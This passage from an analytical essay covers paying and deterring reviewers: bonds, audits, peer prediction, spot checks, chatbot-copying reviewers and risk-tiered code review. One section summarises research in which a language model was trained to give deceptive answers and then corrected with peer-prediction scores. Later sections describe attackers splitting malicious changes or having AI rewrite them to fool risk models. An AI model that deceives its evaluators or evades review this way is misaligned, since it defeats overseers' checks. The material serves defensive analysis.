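The paper's condition for honesty is the one from the inspection game, (1 − π)G − πS < 0, where π is the chance of a challenge. This means π must exceed G/(G + S), although the caption to the paper's payoff diagram gives the stricter G/S. The paper has no data on π and assumes that the holders of two thirds of the network's stake are honest. It announces an evaluation of what light audits and full challenges cost but reports no figures.

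*EigenAI* reports tests of whether reruns match. On one type of chip, 10,000 runs produced identical outputs, and the settings that made this possible slowed the model by 1.8%. Outputs from two different types of chip never matched exactly. During testing, faulty memory also caused mismatches until the developers turned on error correction. In live use, a fault like that could cost an honest provider their stake.

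Human auditors make many more mistakes than a rerun does. Suppose they spot 80% of deliberate faults and wrongly condemn 5% of sound changes, and cheats keep their $500 gain even when caught. With a $4,500 stake, the project has to audit 14.8% of changes to deter cheating, because the deterrent depends on how much more often auditors condemn bad work than good work. At half an hour each, the audits take 74 hours a week. If disputes take another 50, the total exceeds the project's 100 hours.

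Raising the stake to just under $6,700 would cut the audits to 50 hours. Honest submitters would still lose an average of $33 per change to wrong verdicts, because the larger stake would be at risk less often. But each wrong verdict would cost them almost $6,700 instead of $4,500, and the project would have no time left to review the most dangerous changes before accepting them.

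## Paying human judges when there is no answer key

Deposits, challenges and audits all depend on human judges, because someone has to decide who loses the money. A computer can check a calculation by rerunning it, but a person who judges a code change may not have read it properly, and if nobody else knows the right answer, nobody can tell.

### A jury with its own money at stake

In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) propose that jurors put money at risk too. Their scheme is for news and other claims published online. An author attaches a "veracity bond" to a claim, and anyone who disputes it posts a bond of the same size along with evidence. An odd number of jurors, chosen from a pool of people with verified identities, then decides by majority vote. The winner, the jurors and the platform share the loser's bond.

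Jurors receive their share whichever side loses, so they have no financial reason to favour either verdict. Each juror also posts a smaller bond. To get it back, the juror has to vote on time, write an assessment of the evidence and receive an average rating of at least "neutral" from randomly chosen readers who took no part in the dispute. Forfeited juror bonds go to a reserve fund, so neither side profits from them.

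Barbosa and colleagues call their paper exploratory and report no trial. In the hypothetical project with 100 reviewer hours a week, a jury of 21 reviewers who each spent half an hour on a dispute would use 10.5 hours, so the project could settle only nine disputes a week. At $50 a juror, each jury would cost $1,050. If jurors received half of the forfeited bond, each side would have to post $2,100 to cover that.

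The ratings are a bigger problem because the readers who rate the jurors don't know the right verdict either, and a chatbot can write an assessment that looks thorough. The paper says that better jurors should earn more but doesn't specify a formula.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues suggest similar penalties for people who write and review test questions for AI models in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), and have built a prototype. Checking is easier in this setting because contributors commit to their questions and answers in advance, and others can later examine a random selection.

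### Paying for agreement

The obvious way to pay reviewers without an answer key is to pay them when they agree with each other. Suppose that reviewers who read a change judge it correctly 90% of the time, whether it is sound or defective, and that their mistakes are independent. Two such reviewers are both right or both wrong 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If each agreement pays $20, they earn $16.40 per change on average for half an hour's work. Two reviewers who approve everything unread always agree, so they earn $20 per change for no work.

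When reviewers are paid for agreeing with each other, approving everything can pay better than reading the changes, even if everyone else is honest. If 2% of changes are defective, an honest reviewer approves 88.4% of all changes, so someone who approves everything agrees with that reviewer that often. Someone who reads every change agrees only 82% of the time. For these reviewers, reading leads to more agreement only when more than 10% of changes are defective.

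Paying for agreement also discourages reviewers from reporting the defects they find. At a 2% defect rate, most of the alarms these reviewers raise are false, and a second honest reviewer would confirm only 22% of them. A reviewer is therefore more likely to match the majority by keeping quiet, even about a change that looks broken. Juries that pay members for voting with the majority create the same incentive.

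### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a more careful comparison, called peer prediction. As Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, the system uses one reviewer's report to predict what a second reviewer will say, then pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the prediction is.

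For example, suppose that 20% of changes are defective and reviewers are right 90% of the time. If the first reviewer reports a defect, the system predicts a 65% chance that the second will too. If the first reviewer says "fine", the system predicts 12%. The formula pays the most on average when the prediction matches the true probability. Someone who has found a defect would therefore earn less on average by saying "fine", because the system would predict 12% when the real chance is 65%. This reasoning works only if the second reviewer is honest.

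The system also needs the defect rate and the reviewers' accuracy in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, proposed in 2004, avoids this. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. But the method's guarantee requires a very large number of people to judge the same item, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. A code change may have only two reviewers. Dasgupta and Ghosh also note that, under the original form of peer prediction, everyone can give the same answer for every item and earn more than they would by telling the truth.

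Their own solution scores reviewers over several changes. The score is how often two reviewers agree on the same change, minus how often they would agree if each were looking at a different one. The subtracted rate measures the agreement that comes from habit. Honest reviewers in the example report a defect in 26% of changes, so on two different changes they agree 0.26² + 0.74² = 61.5% of the time. They agree on the same change 82% of the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205.

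| | 20% of changes defective | 2% of changes defective |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement on the same change | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Honest agreement on different changes | 0.615 | 0.795 |
| Score if both read | 0.205 | 0.025 |
| Score if both approve everything unread | 0 | 0 |
| Score if one reads and the other approves everything | 0 | 0 |

Two reviewers who always say "fine" now earn nothing, because they agree just as often on different changes as on the same one. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays reviewers more than the one in which everyone works hard and tells the truth. If there is any chance that a trustworthy reviewer is also judging each item, that equilibrium is essentially the only one. The proof covers yes-or-no judgments by people who are right at least half the time.

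### The reward shrinks when defects are rare

If d is the share of changes that are defective and a is the reviewers' accuracy, the honest score is

2d(1 − d)(2a − 1)².

When the defect rate d is small, halving it roughly halves the score. Someone who doesn't read earns zero, so this score is the entire reward for reading. If reading a change costs $50 of a reviewer's time, each point has to be worth $244 when 20% of changes are defective, about $2,000 when 2% are, and nearly $8,000 when 0.5% are.

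The average payment is $50 per change in each case, but at low defect rates a reviewer's earnings depend mostly on luck. Suppose the system compares one shared change with one randomly chosen pair of different changes. At a 2% defect rate, an honest reviewer would gain about $2,000 on 17% of changes, lose the same amount on 14% and get nothing for the rest. Over 100 changes, the reviewer would earn $5,000 on average but have about a one-in-three chance of owing money. At a 20% defect rate, that chance is well under 1%.

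This is another form of the verifier's dilemma. As deposits get better at keeping careless work away, the project has to take larger gambles with its reviewers' pay.

Rules with stronger guarantees are even more sensitive to rare defects. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) look for payment rules that work however accurate the reviewers are. Distorting reports must never raise the average payment, and unrelated reports must earn zero. They prove that if two reviewers share three or fewer items, the only such rule always pays zero. With four or five shared items and yes-or-no reports, exactly one rule works, apart from changes of scale, and others become possible at six. In the four-item rule, the average payment is proportional to the square of the score in the table, so it shrinks by a factor of 67 when the defect rate falls from 20% to 2%, compared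 with a factor of eight for the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

A project could raise the defect rate by planting errors. Adding about 22 defective changes to every 100 ordinary ones would bring the rate from 2% to 20%. But the project knows the right answer for every planted defect, so it could simply grade reviewers on those.

### Spot checks against known answers

Paying reviewers based on trusted verdicts may work better without peer prediction than with it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers an organisation that can get trusted verdicts on only some items, such as a university where students grade each other's essays and teaching assistants regrade some of them. The organisation pays reviewers according to the trusted verdicts where it has them. For the remaining items, it can either use peer prediction or pay a fixed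 amount whatever the reviewer says.

The fixed payment ignores what the other reviewers reported, but Gao and colleagues prove that it never needs more checks than peer prediction, provided that reviewers have a shortcut that would pay them better than honest work if nobody checked. The fixed payment also gives a stronger guarantee. With enough checks, it makes careful work each reviewer's best choice regardless of what the others do, whereas peer prediction only makes careful work the best arrangement for reviewers as a group.

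Peer prediction pays people to do what their colleagues are doing. If students all grade essays by length, or all by the number of spelling mistakes, their grades will agree. A student who reads the essays properly will then disagree with the rest and earn less. Checks on the grades have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading, while under a fixed payment they only have to make up for the effort.

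Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks in a footnote as "very wasteful of effort." The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about shortcuts. In the earlier model, reviewers who make no effort can only guess, so they have nothing to coordinate on. The later model seems closer to real reviewing, where reviewers could coordinate on things anyone can see, such as a change's length, its author and whether it passed the automated tests. The evidence also somewhat favours checks. Gao and colleagues report that fixed pay with spot checks worked well over three years in a large class, while experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results, and in one of them participants colluded on uninformative answers.

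Their result accounts for the number of checks but not the cost of the payments, so it suits course grades better than cash. It also requires trusted verdicts, which an organisation may not have for questions of taste or for research whose value won't be clear for years.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) puts payment schemes on one scale by rating each by the share of items an organisation would have to check to get the same result. If peer prediction scored 0.3 for a project with 1,000 changes a week, it would work as well as having trusted verdicts on 300 of them, which would take 150 hours to produce at half an hour each.

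### Choosing the test items

Scoring reviewers on a random sample of real changes would not work well when defects are rare. If 2% of changes are defective, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time and looks better than an honest reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The test items should therefore include a much higher proportion of defects than the real changes do.

Suppose that one change in ten is a test, half of the tests are defective, and reviewers can't tell which changes are tests. Blind approvers fail half of the tests and honest reviewers fail a tenth. Let c be the cost of reading, p the share of changes that are tests, and F the penalty for a wrong answer. Reading is worthwhile if

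p × (0.5 − 0.1) × F > c.

If reading a change costs $50 and p is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $1,250. A fee of $62.50 per change would cover an honest reviewer's time and expected penalties, and leave a blind approver with nothing. After 100 changes, the honest reviewer would again have earned about $5,000 on average, but would almost never owe money, because owing money would take six wrong answers on ten tests.

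The project needs a supply of changes with known answers, such as old changes whose defects came to light later, changes with planted bugs, or changes that a maintainer has already examined thoroughly. It would have to replace them regularly, because reviewers may recognise them or tell each other the answers. A random audit of a submission can also grade the reviewer who approved it, so one half-hour audit gives both the submitter and the reviewer a reason to be careful.

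### Agreement through a shared chatbot

Reviewers can now all paste a change into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, which is a much better shortcut than the crude ones Gao and colleagues worried about in 2016.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule penalises people who always give the same answer, but not people who copy varied answers from the same source. Suppose two reviewers copy a chatbot that flags 20% of changes and gives both of them the same verdict. Their verdicts always match on the same change and match 68% of the time on different changes, so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Honest reviewers score 0.205 when 20% of changes are defective and 0.025 when 2% are. The copiers would still score 0.32 if the chatbot picked that 20% by length.

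Real chatbots don't agree perfectly, but they agree more with each other than with people. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. A detector had labelled 21% of them as entirely AI-generated. They also had AI agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 of the papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The agents also repeated phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

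AI reviews may still be good. Another AI conference, AAAI, gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses in which people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the conference can run the model itself at little cost, so if it pays a person who copies the model's review, it gets nothing it couldn't have produced itself. Two copied reviews also look like independent confirmation.

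A conference that bans the practice needs a way to detect it. In 2026, ICML, another large AI conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models. Baumann and colleagues report that it used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use them. ICML flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. A watermark can show that a reviewer used a model, but not whether the reviewer also read the paper.

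### Why participation can rise as effort falls

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models what happens when people can produce a plausible review without reading anything. Accepting an invitation to review takes some trouble, and a convincing report earns the reviewer goodwill from the editor. Suppose the trouble costs $20, the goodwill is worth $50, and reading the paper costs between nothing and $60, depending on the person.

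Without AI, reviewers accept only if reading costs them less than $30. In this example, half of them accept, and all of those read. An AI report that is 40% as convincing as a real one earns $20 of goodwill, which just covers the trouble of accepting. At that point the other half start to accept without reading. The editor has twice as many willing reviewers, but the share who read drops suddenly from 100% to 50%. Once AI reports are 80% as convincing, only a sixth of reviewers read.

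Paying everyone a flat fee can make reviewing without reading worthwhile sooner as AI reports improve. In the example, a $10 fee would at first attract more people who read, but reviewing without reading would become worthwhile once AI reports were 20% as convincing as real ones. A penalty has the opposite effect. If reviewers who don't read face a 10% chance of detection and a $250 penalty, they gain nothing by accepting, even if an AI report looks as good as a real one.

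Hakobyan mostly assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection, so detection only lets the editor discard bad reports afterwards. Hakobyan recommends that journals invest in detection and accept a larger share of papers once AI-written reviews are common. Better reviewing gives authors more reason to put effort into polishing their papers, and a higher acceptance rate compensates them. This result is theoretical and depends on how the model treats that polishing.

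### Paying only for what the model missed

An organisation can also adjust peer prediction so that it doesn't reward agreement that comes from copying a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a rule for people who label data. The organisation first gets its own labels from a language model. As before, it then compares reviewers' agreement on the same item with their agreement across different items, but only among items that the model gave the same label. Two people who copy the model say "fine" for every item it labelled "fine", so they agree as much across different items as on the same item and score zero.

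Honest reviewers score less than before, because the rule no longer rewards them for finding what the model also found. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time, the defect rate is 20%, and the model makes its mistakes independently. The honest score falls from 0.205 to 0.15 if the model is right 80% of the time, and to 0.055 if it is right 95% of the time. The drop is reasonable, since reviewers add less information to a better model, but it makes their pay depend even more on luck.

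Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on real data in which people had labelled offensive comments or said which chatbot answers they preferred. They replaced some of these labellers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen genuine labeller would outscore a randomly chosen cheat, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The figures in brackets are for the least favourable tenth of the cheat mixtures tested.

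| Task | Plain agreement | Multi-item rule | Multi-item rule, adjusted for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preference between answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The adjustment matters most for preferences, where the ordinary rule sometimes does worse than guessing. But the cheats in this test used the same model as the organisation. When the two models differ, copied answers can still resemble human ones in ways the adjustment doesn't remove. The adjusted rule also fails against some people who do the work and then blend their answers with the model's, although few labellers are likely to go to that much trouble to cheat.

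Spot checks need a similar adjustment. If a chatbot gets 80% of the test items right, reviewers who copy it are only slightly less accurate than those who read, so the penalty in the earlier example has to rise from $1,250 to $5,000. The project could instead run the chatbot on its test items first and choose more of the ones it gets wrong, but not only those, because reviewers would learn to reverse its verdict. If the chatbot is right on half of the selected items, copying or reversing its verdict is no better than a coin toss, and $1,250 is enough again, provided that people who read are still right 90% of the time on the harder selection.

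### Scoring written reviews

A written review may explain exactly what is wrong, so it can contain more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Until recently, peer prediction couldn't use text because nobody could calculate how likely one review was, given another, but language models can now estimate this.

Lu and colleagues tried two designs. The first scores a review higher the more it helps a language model predict another person's review of the same paper. The second counts only the help beyond what the paper's abstract provides, so a reviewer can't score well by summarising the paper. In both designs, a model first rewrites the reviews in a standard form to remove similarities of style.

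They tested these designs on reviews from ICLR 2020, written before chatbots were common. In 500 comparisons, they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4 and measured how much the score fell. The average fall was 2.9 points under the first design (standard deviation 20.5) and 5.4 points under the second (standard deviation 14.7). Both falls were statistically significant, but the scores don't reliably separate a single human review from a GPT-4 one. If the differences are normally distributed, the human review scores higher than the GPT-4 review 56% of the time under the first design and 64% under the second. Even with the second design, an editor would need about 20 reviews by the same person to have a 95% chance of ranking that person above GPT-4.

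Those results are also for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The AAAI survey suggests that newer models write much better reviews, so the gap may have closed or reversed. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses the same idea to rank language models by the quality of the reviews they write. It found that its score was harder than a grade from GPT-4o to inflate by rephrasing or lengthening a review.

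### Scoring AI answers

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to AI systems. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen score an answer by how much it helps a small language model predict other models' answers. They reason that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who doesn't can't predict the right answer.

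Researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using those scores worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to grade the answers directly. Peer prediction also detected deception better as the size gap between the models grew. This is encouraging for people who have to judge work they could not have produced themselves.

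The method took roughly two to three times as much computing as direct grading. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested whether related scores could tell pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response was problematic. The scores ranked the two kinds of pair correctly between 64% and 77% of the time, depending on the task.

Qiu and colleagues prove their guarantee for a model that deceives on its own, not for several that deceive together. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes without coordinating, and a score based on how well their answers predict each other could then reward those mistakes.

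## Matching the stake to the risk

In the examples so far, every change sent to the hypothetical project has carried the same bond and the same chance of an audit. But a spelling correction can do far less damage than a change to the code that checks passwords. A bond large enough to deter someone from tampering with the password code would also stop people from correcting spelling. A project can sort changes into risk tiers and require a larger stake for the higher ones. Reviewers then also use the tiers to decide which changes to open first and how thoroughly to read them.

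### Who decides how risky a change is

The submitter can declare the risk, reviewers can assign it, or the institution can compute it.

Submitters know what they changed, and asking them takes no review time, but they may lie. At Cantina, where rewards rise with severity, bug hunters have a reason to exaggerate it. People who send code are tempted to understate the risk, because a lower tier means a smaller bond and less scrutiny. Reviewers are harder to fool, but spending two minutes on each of 1,000 changes would take 33 of the project's 100 hours, and two minutes is too short to find something the sender has hidden.

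Meta computes the risk of each change with a system called RADAR, which involves no money and handles only changes from Meta's own staff and AI tools. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that ranks each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. By default, a change that a person wrote can skip prior human review only if it ranks among the safest 5%. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI tools and the safest 50% for approved sets of AI instructions with a strong safety record. To qualify, a set of instructions must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and had few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers.

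A language model then reads the change, and if it finds any sign of a bug or security flaw, the change goes to a person. Approved AI changes are held for a set period, much like a challenge window, during which a human can still reject them. Some code never qualifies, including open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting rules.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 by the time of the paper. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but Adams and colleagues don't give separate incident rates before and after.

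The ranking itself could be useful. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In the hypothetical project, the 100 flagged changes would include 12 of the 20 defective ones. Reviewing those 100 would take 50 hours, whereas 100 hours of random review would find only four defective changes. However, Meta's staff have little reason to disguise a risky change, and a project that accepts work from strangers can't assume the same of its contributors.

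### Review load is not danger

It is easier to compute how long a submission will take to review than how much harm it could do. Naito proposes a score based only on features that a computer can count, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application. Each count is divided by the median for past submissions in the field, and the score with equal weights is

max(1, x₁) × max(1, x₂) × max(1, x₃),

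where the x's are those ratios. An institution can raise each factor to a power to give it more or less weight. A submission at twice the median on all three features scores 8. One with ten times the median number of pages but a fifth of the median on the other two scores 10. Without the floor of 1, it would score only 0.4, so people could hide an enormous document behind a short list of references.

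Anyone whose submission scores above a threshold would face an extra burden in proportion to the score. Naito gives the example of waiting in person at an office but doesn't recommend it. Waiting deters people who send many submissions of little value, but not someone with a lot to gain. If a submission at twice the threshold is worth $10,000 to someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the wait would have to be more than 333 hours to deter them.

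The score is a guess at how much work a review will take, and nobody has yet compared it with recorded review times. It doesn't measure how much harm a contribution could do. If a software project based the score on the number of lines and files changed, a ten-line change to the password code would get the lowest possible score, and 5,000 lines of generated documentation would get a very high one. The score could help set a fee that covers reviewers' time, but it is a poor basis for a bond against harm.

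People also adapt to whatever an institution counts. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that Naito cites. Similarly, someone can split a submission four times the median length into four that each score 1, which is one reason the proposal limits submissions per person.

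Some companies decide how much review a change gets from its size and a rough measure of its risk. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes its AI code reviewer in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). According to a summary on the website sysdesign-wiki, changes of up to 10 lines get a light review and changes of up to 100 lines get a fuller one, but security-sensitive changes of any length get the full set of AI specialists. The two lighter reviews cost an average of 20 and 67 cents, so Cloudflare can afford to choose the more expensive tier when in doubt, while a project that relies on human reviewers has less room to do so.

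### What a large voluntary stake means

The amount a submitter chooses to stake can also indicate how risky a contribution is. Barbosa and colleagues propose a scheme for online content in which a large bond signals the author's confidence and makes the content more prominent. A code project could similarly give lighter review to contributions with large bonds.

Suppose a careful submitter's changes have a 1% chance of a serious defect and a careless submitter's have a 10% chance. Reviewers check one change in five, and quick acceptance is worth $10 to either submitter. A $1,000 bond costs the careful submitter $2 on average and the careless one $20. Only the careful submitter will post it, so in this example the bond distinguishes the two.

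But if the project responds by reviewing only 2% of the changes with large bonds, the careless submitter's average loss falls to $2, and posting the bond becomes worthwhile for careful and careless submitters alike. The bond would have to exceed $5,000 to deter the careless one. Lighter review therefore makes a large bond weaker evidence of careful work, which was the reason for reviewing those changes less. Lighter review also appeals most to someone who has hidden a fault and would gladly pay to keep reviewers away.

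A large stake can instead be read as a sign that a contribution is important and deserves a closer look. Jurors in Barbosa and colleagues' scheme would have a reason to give large bonds more attention, because they are paid a fraction of the bond. If that fraction were fixed, a dispute over a $10,000 bond would pay 100 times as much as one over a $100 bond, and jurors might neglect the smaller one. Barbosa and colleagues suggest a logarithmic scale, which could reduce that ratio to two. However, a large bond can also keep challengers away, because a reader who spots an error in a claim with a $10,000 bond needs another $10,000 to dispute it.

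Giving deeper review in return for a larger stake suits bug reports and papers, because they don't benefit their senders until someone reads them. It doesn't suit code that a project accepts by default, because anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny will stake as little as possible. A sensible compromise is for the project to calculate a minimum stake and depth of review from the change itself. Submitters could then stake more to get an earlier review, but never a lighter one.

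### Low-stake sneaking

Suppose the project sorts its 1,000 weekly changes into three tiers. Reviewers notice 90% of the serious faults in the changes they open, and they spend an hour on each critical change and half an hour on each of the others. An attacker wants to slip in a hidden fault worth $50,000 if it gets through.

| Tier | Changes a week | Bond | Share reviewed | Reviewer hours | Chance of catching the fault | Attacker's average profit |
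|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 700 | $100 | 2% | 7 | 1.8% | $49,098 |
| Ordinary | 250 | $1,000 | 20% | 25 | 18% | $40,820 |
| Critical | 50 | $5,000 | 100% | 50 | 90% | $500 |

The tiers use 82 of the project's 100 review hours and concentrate them on the changes that matter most. An attacker whose change lands in the critical tier barely profits, but one whose change passes as minor makes almost as much as if nobody checked anything. Passing off a risky contribution as minor is called low-stake sneaking. Because of it, the lowest tier a risky change can slip into determines how well the project can defend itself.

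A bond S deters someone who stands to gain G only if the chance of being caught exceeds G/(G + S). For a gain of $50,000, that threshold is 99.8% with a $100 bond and 90.9% with a $5,000 bond. Making the bond fifty times as large lowers the threshold by only about nine percentage points because even $5,000 is small next to the gain.

Bonds deter nuisance submissions much better than they deter attacks. If automated tests or users expose half of all careless changes, a $100 bond deters anyone who gains less than $100 from each. Someone who sends AI-written changes in bulk usually gains little from each one and doesn't try to hide its faults. An attacker with a lot to gain hides the faults and can treat the bond as a minor expense.

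*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses "fast lanes" for low-risk changes and warns that a high-risk change placed in one could bypass the review it needs. Even a small error rate matters, because attackers look for the errors. If they can run the project's risk model themselves, they can have an AI rewrite a change until the model rates it as low-risk.

Attackers can also split a critical change into several minor ones. One might add a setting that nothing uses, another might let that setting name a file, and a third might run whatever the file contains. The changes are dangerous only in combination, so each looks harmless on its own. Suppose an attacker uses five parts, and a reviewer who opens one has a 10% chance of recognising the plan. If reviewers check 2% of minor changes, they have about a 1% chance of catching the attack, compared with 90% for the original change.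 The attacker's average profit rises from $500 to about $49,500.

Splitting also lets the attacker recover the bonds on the early parts before sending the last one. A project can respond by rating the combined effect of a contributor's recent changes to the same component, but this doesn't work if the parts come from different accounts.

### Why a larger penalty runs out

A well-known economic argument supports demanding a far larger bond. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, points out that catching offenders is expensive, while collecting a fine costs society little. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a lower chance of conviction with a proportionally larger fine deters them just as well and saves money on police and courts. By the same logic, the project could deter a $50,000 attack with a 10% chance of detection and a $450,000 bond, or with a 1% chance and a $4.95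 million bond.

Becker also notes that people with judicial experience generally think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In his model, this is true of offenders who like risk. A 1% chance of losing $4.95 million would deter a gambler less than a 10% chance of losing $450,000. Rare audits with enormous penalties are therefore weakest against reckless people.

A more basic limit is that nobody can pay more than they own. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes this limit and finds that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is everything they have. Even that deters too little if their wealth is less than the harm divided by the chance of detection, which is $500,000 for $50,000 of harm and a 10% chance. Very large penalties can also make juries reluctant to convict. Maintainers might likewise hesitate to take $450,000 from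 a volunteer over a bug that could have been an honest mistake.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a judgment in full "judgment proof." *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often, because someone else will bear part of the harm.

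A bond solves part of this problem because the project already holds the money, so the submitter can't hide or spend it. But it also excludes anyone who can't raise the money in advance, as a minimum wealth requirement would. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in damage, but where an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. Requiring operators to have $2 million in assets would exclude some who would willingly pay the $100,000.

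*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. People who own almost enough to pay for the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them does more harm than good. The proof assumes that people influence only how likely an accident is. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh) finds that when people influence how much harm an accident does, it can be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay for it. An attacker influences the amount of harm by choosing the target, which is an argument for refusing strangers' changes to the most dangerous code, whatever they offer to stake.

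A small bond can encourage more care if the project takes it only when the submitter was careless. Suppose that testing a change costs $8 and cuts the chance that reviewers find a defect from 10% to 5%. If the submitter loses a $100 bond for any defect, testing saves only $5 on average, so it isn't worth doing. If the submitter loses the bond only for a defect in an untested change, testing saves $10. Shavell shows that liability for negligence has this advantage over liability for all harm. However, an attacker can also run the tests and keep the bond even if reviewers find a defect.

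### Raising the chance of detection

Larger bonds soon become unaffordable, so the remaining option is to catch more of the faults. One way to do this is to set a minimum audit rate for every tier, including the lowest. If the project used all 18 of its spare hours each week on minor changes, it could review about 7% of them instead of 2%. A $100 bond would then deter someone who stood to gain up to about $7 from a bad change, rather than $2, but it still wouldn't stop a serious attacker.

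The minimum rate is more useful for estimating how often changes are put in the wrong tier. At 2%, reviewers audit about 730 minor changes a year. If one in 100 belongs in a higher tier, they should find about seven, enough for a rough estimate and some idea of what the risk model misses.

The project can also set the stake by what a change can affect, regardless of its length or description. *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a plan from the code host GitLab, includes signals such as how many services depend on the changed code, whether it is in a shared library or a security-sensitive directory, and how often that area has caused incidents. An attacker can shorten a change or call it a cleanup, but can't tamper with passwords without changing something that affects them.

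Working out what a change can affect is the hard part, because a test or build script may look unimportant and still run with access to everything. Meta's system blocks automatic merging for AI instructions with words such as "test" in their names, so that nobody changes the testing system without human oversight. Caution also takes time, because each change moved from minor to critical needs about one more hour of review. A rule that moved 100 changes would add nearly 100 hours a week.

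A third remedy is to hold bonds long after acceptance, because people find faults as they use the code. Suppose that people find 10% of the remaining hidden faults each month, and that an attacker whose fault is found loses both the bond and the $50,000. The $5,000 bond in the critical tier would then deter the attack if the project held it for one month. The project would have to hold the $1,000 bond for three years and the $100 bond for almost five.

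Holding every $1,000 bond for three years would tie up about $39 million of contributors' money. At 5% interest, each bond would cost an honest submitter $150. A contributor could post one bond to cover many changes, as operators on Arbitrum do, but then someone who hid faults in ten changes would lose only one bond. After three years it may also be unclear who caused a fault, since other people will have edited the same code.

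Long-held bonds work better against carelessness than against theft. An attacker who steals $50,000 in the first week still profits if the bond is smaller than that, no matter how long the project holds it.

### Letting an insurer price the risk

Insurance could help people who can't afford a large bond. If a critical change has a 0.1% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, a fair premium is $50, before the insurer's costs. The submitter wouldn't need to post a $50,000 bond, and the insurer would compensate the victims if harm occurred.

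Few people would buy such insurance voluntarily. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they could never have paid. A project would therefore have to require the insurance, and whether that improves the work depends on what the insurer can see.

Shavell considers a person with $100,000 who could cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer who can observe the precaution, the same reduction saves $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't observe it, the premium stays the same, and the person has less reason to be careful than without insurance. Compulsory insurance can then be worse than an asset requirement.

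To tell careful submitters from careless ones, an insurer of code changes would have to examine the code, or at least each submitter's methods and record. Submitters would then be paying for some of the review, which would be welcome if the insurer did it well. But if the insurer charged everyone $50, an attacker would pay no more than an honest contributor, and the insurer would cover the damage.

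## Collusion, false identities and attacks that exhaust reviewers

The calculations so far treat submitters, challengers and adjudicators as separate people who act alone. But one person can open several accounts, and people can pay each other to cooperate. They can use these tactics to recover part of a forfeited bond, take two prizes in one contest, overload adjudicators with pointless disputes or buy a verdict.

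### Disputing your own work

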